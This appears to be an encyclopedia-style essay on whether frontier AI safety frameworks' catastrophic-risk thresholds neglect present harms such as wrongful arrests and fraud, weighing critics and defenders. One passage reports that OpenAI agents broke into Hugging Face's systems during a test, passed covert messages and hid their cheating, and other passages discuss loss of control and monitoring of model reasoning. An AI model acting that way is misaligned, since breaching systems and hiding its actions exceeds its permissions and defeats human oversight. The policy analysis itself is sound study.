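# The critique that AI catastrophic-risk thresholds neglect present harms

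## What capability thresholds are and what they count

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a named field, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, at which the developer of an AI model commits to adding stronger safeguards or halting. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set their thresholds in public policies called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed the idea. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to these company policies.

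Critics object that capability thresholds direct attention to disasters that an advanced model might one day help cause. AI systems in ordinary use already lead to wrongful arrests and help scammers, and no threshold counts those harms. Whether the objection holds depends a good deal on what the thresholds count and how they are set.

### How a framework works

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The framework is a convenient example because it sets out the whole procedure in about twenty pages.

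Developers first choose which risks to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, which the company had dropped from an older framework a year before; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Other developers choose similar risks. METR found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Two companies covered a wider range of harms. Cohere included child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination at scale. But METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of three of the twelve companies, including these two.

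Next the developer works out who would attempt the harm, what they currently lack, and which of those gaps a model could fill. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes this step most precisely. The company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm by one of them. For CBRN, OpenAI concentrates on biology, where it expects the most severe outcomes. It does much less on nuclear weapons because the necessary knowledge is classified and a bomb-maker would still have to obtain fissile material.

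The developer derives the threshold from the threat. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. The table gives shortened versions of the CBRN and cyber tiers.

| Tier | CBRN | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model offers little beyond public information or a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. | The model is about as useful as public resources, or gives material help to attacks that use known methods. |
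| 2 | The model enables a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. | The model gives small organisations substantial new power, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. |
| 3 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish, using connected equipment, without human help. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. |

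Most of these entries are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools available without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline. For the novice in tier 2, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its example of a baseline for new kinds of weapon. A fixed date matters because if each developer compared its new model with last month's rivals, every model might show a small uplift while the total kept growing.

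Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations that approximate the dangerous ability, since no one can give a novice a pathogen to test how much the model helps. Some of these tests can help rule out a tier, but no score on them proves that a model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also consults outside experts and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and makes an overall judgment from all the evidence. When it could not rule out a tier, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it. Google DeepMind builds in a margin differently, by setting "alert thresholds" meant to be triggered early enough that a model does not pass the real threshold between one full assessment and the next.

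In the last step, OpenAI estimates how much risk remains with safeguards in place and decides whether to release the model. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If too much risk remains, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures bring the risk down.

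OpenAI went through these steps publicly in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still under development. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's older framework, and its wording matches tier 3 in the table almost exactly. OpenAI tightened its controls on testing, set monitors to watch the model's reasoning and actions, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. A threshold can therefore interrupt work on a model before its release, based on evidence of what the model can do.

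A threshold may not firmly bind the developer that sets it. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still pauses when it sees fit. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as voluntary and not a response to any incident, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI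 improving*.

Google DeepMind has a different kind of discretion because it considers what other public models can already do when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If rival models are as capable and have few safeguards, it may judge that its own release adds little danger. That is reasonable for any single release, but it lets the baseline move again as rivals release more capable models, which a fixed date was supposed to prevent.

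### The versions in force

Developers revise these documents often, so a criticism that was fair to one version may not apply to the next. Google DeepMind's framework is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated Anthropic's policy as current on 12 November, two days after the company disclosed that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based that finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones.

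OpenAI has both the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025, and the newer governance framework with the tiers above. When it published the newer one, OpenAI (2026) described the older as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the older framework. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI's practices have changed. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development and new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed. The company also mentions holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet OpenAI's standards.

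### How large a harm must be

Many frameworks and laws set a severity floor, the minimum size of harm below which a risk does not count. Under OpenAI's governance framework, severe harm includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The framework does not explicitly exclude smaller harms.

The figures come from California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a framework and to define in it the thresholds by which they recognise a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Size alone is not enough. The incident must also take one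 of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a somewhat higher minimum of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to the Californian text.

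The floor OpenAI chose for itself is far higher than either. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that is 40 times California's floor in casualties and 200 times in money. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either instantaneous or beyond remedy. Damage that builds up slowly and can be repaired therefore does not qualify, however large it grows.

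Anthropic gives no figure. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and the company addresses statutory definitions such as California's in separate documents. The policy is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, referring to those whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. In April 2026, Google DeepMind extended its thresholds to smaller harms by adding a second, lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks it calls significant rather than severe. These cover CBRN, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions, all subjects that its existing thresholds already covered.

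None of these companies holds that smaller harms are unimportant. For other concerns, Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider rules on responsible AI. The floor determines which harms the framework covers, and therefore which harms a company has said in advance might lead it to hold back a model.

### Which systems the rules cover

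Legislators need a way to specify which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. They have settled on compute thresholds, under which a rule covers a model only if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those spent on later fine-tuning. The European Union's is 10<sup>25</sup>, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can calculate it from their own records and because the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models. But it is only a proxy for capability, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on it.

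The rules also cover only general-purpose models, such as large language models, that can do many kinds of task, and this limit matters more for this dispute. Under California's act, a frontier model must have been trained on a broad set of data and designed for general output and a wide range of tasks. Specialised AI tools are built for one field or task, such as matching faces, designing proteins or selecting military targets, and most need far less computing power than the law's threshold. A face-matching program that exceeded the threshold would still fall outside the law because it does only one thing. The company frameworks leave out other firms' specialised tools because each developer writes its framework for its own most advanced models.

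The line is not always clear, because a software company can build a general-purpose model into a single-purpose product, and the developer's safeguards may still apply. But a face-matching program bought by a police force is usually not something any frontier framework was written to cover.

### The same test for different harms

California's $1 billion floor applies to each incident separately, so it can exclude harm that is larger in total but spread across many incidents. Suppose criminals use a language model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, in separate incidents. The total loss is $2 billion, but the fraud does not meet the floor because no single incident costs more than $2,000. A single theft of $1.1 billion from a bank would meet it, although the loss is little more than half as large.

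Meeting the floor does not by itself make the theft a catastrophic risk in California. The model would also have to carry it out without meaningful human oversight, or the theft would have to fit one of the other forms on the list. Whether the fraud counts depends largely on the meaning of "single incident", which OpenAI leaves undefined. A lawyer could argue that one group running one campaign with one system had caused one incident with a million victims, in which case the fraud would count. Neither crime comes close to OpenAI's own floor of hundreds of billions of dollars.

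Safeguards can also prevent some harms below the floor. Tier 2 in the cyber table covers models that automate and multiply existing kinds of attack, and a developer that guards against this ability will probably stop some ordinary crime as well. The floor determines which abilities the developer looks for, but the developer can still act against smaller crimes that depend on the same ability.

Capability thresholds do not capture a harm such as a false arrest. Suppose a face-matching program links a blurred image from a shop camera to the wrong man, and the police hold him for a week. The program is too specialised to meet the compute threshold or the requirement of generality, and mistaken identity is not in any of OpenAI's four categories. The harm also falls below the severity thresholds, since nobody has died and one man has lost wages and liberty. Ten thousand such arrests would still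 fall below them, because each would be a separate incident.

A hypothetical biological plot meets every condition of the same test. A man with an undergraduate course in biology asks a large language model to help him grow and spread a known pathogen. The model is general-purpose and above the compute threshold, the field is CBRN, the man is the novice of tier 2, and a successful release could kill more than 50 people at once. The plot counts even if no such man exists, because the developer measures whether the model could help him.

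Critics argue that capability thresholds misdirect public attention and effort by covering catastrophic plots that may never happen but not harms that have already occurred, such as false arrests. Defenders argue that harms too large to undo need their own rules before they occur, and that other laws should deal with false arrests.

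## The case against the thresholds

Critics of the thresholds agree more on their conclusion than on the reasons for it. They make at least five arguments, about the evidence for catastrophe, the reach of the rules, how companies choose which risks to track, the engineering, and the motives of those who warn of disaster. Each argument depends on a premise that the others do not need, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

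### Documented harm and hypothetical misuse

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that policy should follow peer-reviewed research into harm that people have suffered. In their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that AI tools already on the market lead to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, and that programs that manage workers cheat them of wages. They contrasted these harms with the "risk of extinction from AI" that hundreds of industry leaders had warned of that year in a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

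Hanna and Bender gave two reasons for calling the catastrophic scenarios imaginary. First, they faulted the research behind the scenarios, much of which came from corporate laboratories. For example, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but outsiders could not check this because the company would not release or describe the data. Second, they held that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason, which would mean the models could hardly teach anyone to make a pathogen. They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase.

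In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini wrote that police robots, self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly, and software that mistakes people for criminal suspects can already endanger lives. She concluded that such systems are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". She also wants AI kept out of weapons because the weapons would kill people, not because she expects a superintelligence to turn on its makers.

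Events in 2026 contradict the comparison of AI to a Magic 8 Ball. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though sceptical of predictions of doom, reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The agents passed messages to each other covertly and hid their cheating. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. Barrett, a critic of the AI companies, mentions in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026) an Anthropic report from September about criminals and state-backed groups that used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens.

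The argument holds up better in a narrower form, which is that present harms have victims, while the evidence for catastrophe consists of abilities, attempts and break-ins that stopped well short of it. Stephen Casper, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette, co-wrote a "pre-mortem" on an AI-enabled terrorist attack large enough to meet California's severity floor. He and his co-authors had to imagine the attack because none had yet happened. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* makes the narrower argument after the events of 2026. It accepts that the break-ins occurred, but denies that anyone has built a superintelligence and argues that the main danger is the mass rollout of systems with no autonomy.

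Much of this criticism is aimed at the fear that machines will go rogue, whereas the CBRN and cyber thresholds mostly concern people who misuse a model. The essay in Breakthrough Journal, for example, is sceptical about machine intentions but still expresses concern about misuse.

Defenders of the thresholds argue that a danger can deserve a rule before it occurs. People who put present harms first "because they are real" are comparing how certain the two kinds of harm are, but not how large. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026), Dean Ball argues that rare catastrophes are a classic case for deliberate regulation because markets and lawsuits often deal badly with them. A court can make a company pay for a false arrest, but there may be nobody who can pay for the damage from an epidemic.

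### What rules about weapons leave out

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal do not dispute that AI can threaten national security. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they object that governments look for the threat in the wrong place. They are concerned with ISTAR, the military term for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which means watching people and choosing whom or what to attack.

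Their argument begins with the fear that a sufficiently powerful model could help someone build a CBRN weapon. People who fear this tend to assume that more computing power in training brings new and unforeseen abilities, which the three authors call an unproven hypothesis. If it were true, the obvious things for a government to control would be the compute used to train a model and the model's weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report who held the weights of powerful models and how those weights were protected. The authors use the word "over-indexing" for policy that focuses this heavily on a single kind of danger.

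Khlaaf and colleagues next argue that the two controls fail even against CBRN weapons. Developers have reproduced the abilities of large models with much less compute, so the number of operations does not indicate what a model can do. Keeping weights secret also offers little protection, because an attacker who can only query a model can still recover some of its training data or train a copy on its output.

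The controls also do not cover existing military uses. Almost no model reached the compute threshold in 2024, so an army could use a commercial model for intelligence work without anyone having to report it under the order. An army could also commission a model tailored to a narrow task, which often does that task better than a general-purpose model, and the controls would not apply to it.

The paper argues that the hardware and methods of AI are mostly familiar, and that systems differ in what they have learned from data. American export law already restricts some military data, and a 2024 order restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to hostile countries, but the order does not cover a model trained on the same data. Such a model can therefore help a foreign army or police force draw up a list of targets from records that companies collected to sell advertising, such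 as where people go and whom they know. Policymakers worry about biological data in models but ignore personal data, even though making a model "unlearn" a record can expose that record to anyone who compares the model before and after.

The authors therefore want governments to consider excluding personal data from commercial models and barring the use of commercial models in military systems. They would also require a traceable record of the data and labour behind any military AI.

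Several steps in the argument are weaker than the argument as a whole. The 2023 order did cover one kind of specialised tool, because it set a lower threshold for biological models. The claim that the compute threshold covers almost no models is out of date, since California adopted the same figure and OpenAI now maintains a framework for the models that the state's law covers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers cited on weights, concerns the theft of only part of a model. Someone with all the weights can do much more, including removing the safeguards and running the model unobserved. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that models with public weights are hard to safeguard and that he expects much of the danger to come from them.

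The most striking examples in *Mind the Gap* are Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems that recommended targets in Gaza. The paper acknowledges that neither is a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose model. That supports its complaint about scope, since a threshold for general-purpose models would never have applied to either system. It also shows a problem with the paper's main remedy, removing personal details from the training data of foundation models. Lavender would have worked just as well if OpenAI had done this, though the proposed rule on traceable records would have applied to Lavender.

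Defenders can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the thresholds *exempt* anything. A law on reactor safety does not exempt cars from having brakes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an Oxford-led paper, finds that most AI-specific risk-management standards were written for narrow systems before frontier models appeared. This suggests that rules for frontier models fill a gap in older standards, although the existence of a standard does not oblige an army to follow it. The stronger charge holds only if attention to CBRN weapons kept governments from acting on surveillance and targeting. The critics say that this attention "occluded" the discussion, but they offer no measurement of the effect.

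Without that causal claim, the argument shows only that the thresholds are insufficient, which is enough for many critics. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American technology law to software that programmers have patched too often. They argue that Congress never dealt with the data brokers, cloud services, search engines and app stores on which AI depends, and is now adding quick fixes for frontier models. They propose an overhaul and a new expert agency. Their case for these changes doesn't depend on the fear of biological weapons being mistaken.

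### How companies choose their risks

A developer that writes its own framework decides which risks it covers. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (July 2026), Andrew Maynard, an academic who studies how institutions deal with risk, examined those decisions by comparing the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. Many such companies keep one set of documents that reflects their own priorities and another that responds to regulators. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". An "orphan risk" is one that matters but that no framework addresses.

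According to Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing*, an Anthropic model drafted the first version of the paper under Maynard's direction, and he then spent three days rewriting it. That is an odd origin for a critique of Anthropic, among others, but anyone can check the paper's comparison because it relies on public documents that carry dates.

Maynard identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass before companies include it in their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. His main example is persuasion.

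OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, released in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion meant using a model to convince people to change their beliefs, and it had its own scale from low to critical. The second version removed it in April 2025. OpenAI said that such risks did not fit a framework for preventing severe harms, though the framework's high severity floor was introduced in the same revision. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would instead prohibit the use of its models for political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. Maynard accepts that these responses were real. They were also discretionary, since OpenAI had published no threshold for them and had not committed in advance to any particular action.

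OpenAI restored persuasion to its list of risks in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation", in the governance framework it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. The category covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in the intervening year, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list. That influence seems to have come from Europe. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models names it as one of four systemic risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The other three make up the rest of OpenAI's current list. The code's treatment of manipulation was itself uncertain for a time. Goldman and Kahn noted that when OpenAI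 dropped persuasion, members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the code had made tests for disinformation voluntary.

The law restored the manipulation category but not the threshold, because the category still has no tiers. OpenAI's stated reason is that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand.

This argument has some merit, because whether a persuasive message does harm depends on who sends it, to whom and how often, and a laboratory test captures little of that. The ability to persuade can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, though a model that does this well could presumably also spread them. A safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release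 and vaguer than a chemical or biological attack, so handling it through the terms of service seemed reasonable.

Monitoring has drawbacks, however. A company that monitors a released model can ban an account, but it has not said in advance what finding would make it delay the next release. It also sees only the use of models on its own services. And the people most at risk from persuasion may not be voters. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected to Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children. Nine months later Google and Character.ai, the maker of a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used it heavily, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. The settlement does not establish what caused the death. But a single death would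 not count as severe under either of OpenAI's frameworks, and the "coordinated campaigns" in the company's new definition do not describe this case.

Persuasion seems to do poorly on each of Maynard's filters. It is hard to measure. It seldom kills people in numbers that anyone can attribute to it, so it falls below the severity floor. An auditor would struggle to tell whether a company had kept a promise about it. Limits on it could also be expensive, because the fluency that makes a model persuasive also helps make it pleasant to use. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered aloud to Goldman and Kahn whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue.

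Because this risk fails on all four counts, the example cannot show which filter excluded it. A company would drop such a risk whether it cared only about sound measurement or only about profit. A better test would be a risk that is easy to measure but expensive to guard against. Cyber offence comes close, and OpenAI kept that category and in August paused some work on Astra because of it. Cost therefore does not always decide which risks a company covers, but it may affect how strictly the company guards against them. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that several frameworks let a developer reduce its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

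Defenders reply that a framework is one tool among several, and that a risk outside it may be better handled elsewhere. Maynard's evidence does not refute this, but it does show that a company's list is a poor guide to which risks matter, because OpenAI's list changed twice in two and a half years and the second change followed the law.

### The standards of older industries

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and West, who also contributed to *Mind the Gap*, criticise the methods of AI developers and safety organisations. They accuse them of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering but discard the standards behind it.

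They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr asked how safe is safe enough. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> deaths per person per year, about the risk people accept in ordinary life, and a design target of 10<sup>-8</sup>. In a country of 100 million people, the limit would allow 10,000 deaths a year and the target would allow one. An engineer can compare a reactor design with figures like these and reject it if the risk is too high.

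Engineers apply the same thinking to protective equipment. A Safety Integrity Level sets how often a safeguard may fail when needed. At level 1 it may fail up to one time in ten, and at level 4 no more than one in 10,000. Aviation standards also depend on context. The American regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and no test exists for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West argue that a model cannot be safe in general either. Good results on a set of puzzles do not show that it can choose military targets reliably.

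Frontier frameworks look vague beside this. The authors quote aims such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe", with no probability attached and no definition of catastrophe. They also object to what has happened to two technical terms:

- A safety case, in the older industries, is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It has to meet a target that somebody else set beforehand. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version they criticise, used the safety case to set the target.
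- Red-teaming, in computer security, is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and repel intruders. AI developers use the word for probing a model until it produces something harmful, without specifying the setting in which the output would do harm.

The dispute over terms is also about authority. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much to tolerate. A company that decides both how dangerous its model is and how much danger is acceptable takes on the public's role. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the tolerances, and they admit that this could take years or decades.

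Starr's work also applies to the severity floor. Engineers distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Starr observed that democracies weigh both, while autocracies and armies lean towards societal risk. A floor set for a single incident covers only societal risk, so it misses harm spread across many incidents. This is true whether or not one accepts the critics' suggestion that such a scale is typical of autocracies.

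People who fear catastrophe accept much of this criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants better evidence before any discussion of auditing. The frameworks can also be compared with practice in other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

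The main disagreement is over whether the old methods transfer to AI models. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years. A new model has no such record, and someone trying to misuse it will look for the one request that works, so past failures are a poor guide to future ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats general-purpose systems as a case that most existing AI standards were not written to cover. Khlaaf and West draw the opposite lesson from the same difficulty, arguing that nobody should put a model to a critical use unless it can be shown to meet the standard for that use. They also reject the idea that a model is safe enough once it does better than the average person, because models fail in ways that people do not and that are hard to predict.

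Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "threshold". Starr uses it to mean a limit on harm, above which a system is unacceptable. A capability threshold is a trigger for more protection. Like a smoke alarm, a trigger can be useful without specifying a number of deaths. But it does not limit how much risk may remain after the protection is in place, and the frameworks leave that to the company's judgment.

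The claim that standards have been lowered is true in some cases but not others. Military standards already exist for testing systems that find targets, so an army that puts a language model into such a system and relies on a general capability test is lowering the standard. Khlaaf and West describe this happening at the US Department of Defense, where a task force on foundation models used capability evaluations and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Chatbots released to the public had no comparable earlier standard, so a company's framework for them may be too weak, but it replaced very little.

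The meaning of "safety" is also in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a work of philosophy, recommends a broad definition that covers every effort to prevent harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, and recommends judging each effort on its merits. Khlaaf and West prefer the engineering definition, which is tied to a particular system in use. Under either definition, a developer could not call a model safe merely because it stayed below the developer's catastrophic-risk thresholds.

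### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present ones look small and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they have built.

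Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That March, some executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning of extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. Some months later, she pushed to weaken the Act. This sequence fits his theory, but it would also fit ordinary lobbying, and it does not show that the warnings changed her mind. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and that the executives more probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

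Newer versions disagree about what the companies gain. Barrett calls the executives' dire warnings a misdirection play in which they pose as passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports a suspicion that predictions of doom advertise the product's power before a share sale. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that companies that are spending too fast may want a slowdown for financial reasons. These motives could coexist, but if critics explain speeding up as a way to sell shares and slowing down as a way to save cash, their theory fits either outcome and so predicts very little. The essay in Breakthrough Journal similarly notes that developers voice the most extreme fears, which one camp takes as proof of danger and the other as proof of self-interest.

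A company's motive for making a claim affects how much its word should count, but cannot show that the claim is false. A drug company profits from saying that its medicine works, and sometimes the medicine does work. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that frontier models are dangerous. If companies would warn of danger nine times in ten when it exists and three times in ten when it does not, a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If they profit from warnings and would issue them nine times in ten either way, the estimate should stay at 10%, because the warning is not evidence for or against the danger.

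The argument is therefore not a good reason to dismiss catastrophic risk, but it is a good reason to want evidence that does not come from the companies. It also suggests giving more weight to warnings from people who gave something up to make them. According to Zeteo, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and he denied that such predictions were a marketing stunt. A researcher who gives up a job is more credible than an executive who is about to sell shares. Anthropic's own prospectus is harder to interpret. In it, the company warns investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to the Harvard Gazette, but a company might write that from conviction, to impress buyers or on its lawyers' advice.

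A company's motive matters most when it also proposes the rule. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill, described by Politico and quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Zeteo unfairly reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people; a limit on one power of government does not make lesser harms lawful. The bill matters more for Maynard's safety differential, because if the company drafts the law, its list of risks will match the regulators' list even though nobody has added a risk to either.

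## The case for putting the gravest risks first

Legislators usually write safety rules after people have been hurt. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, recall that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died in the meantime, but each crash killed only a few and left others to study it. The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligent AI. They argue that nobody can learn this way from a technology whose first serious accident might kill everyone.

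Most people who write capability thresholds have smaller disasters in mind but reason similarly. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers a catastrophic outcome only if people would feel its effects at once or would have no feasible way to remedy them. OpenAI applies almost the same test. Defenders add that safeguards take time to build, that other laws already deal with smaller harms, and that a company is more likely to keep a short list of promises than a long one.

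### Severity and probability

A wrongful death is also irreversible for the person who dies, but the defenders' argument is about whether a society can recover from a harm and correct the mistake behind it. Read this way, the argument supports a high severity floor better than a low one. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from crashes that killed more than 50 people, so society would still learn something from a disaster at California's floor, terrible as it would be. After an epidemic that killed millions, there might be much less chance to apply the lesson.

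Severity alone is not enough to decide where effort should go, because a terrible event may be extremely unlikely. The usual remedy is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability to get the expected harm. Suppose an engineered pathogen would kill a million people, and safeguards costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of its release.

| Yearly chance of release without safeguards | Expected deaths per year | Cost of safeguards per expected life saved |
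|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 250 | $8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $200 million |

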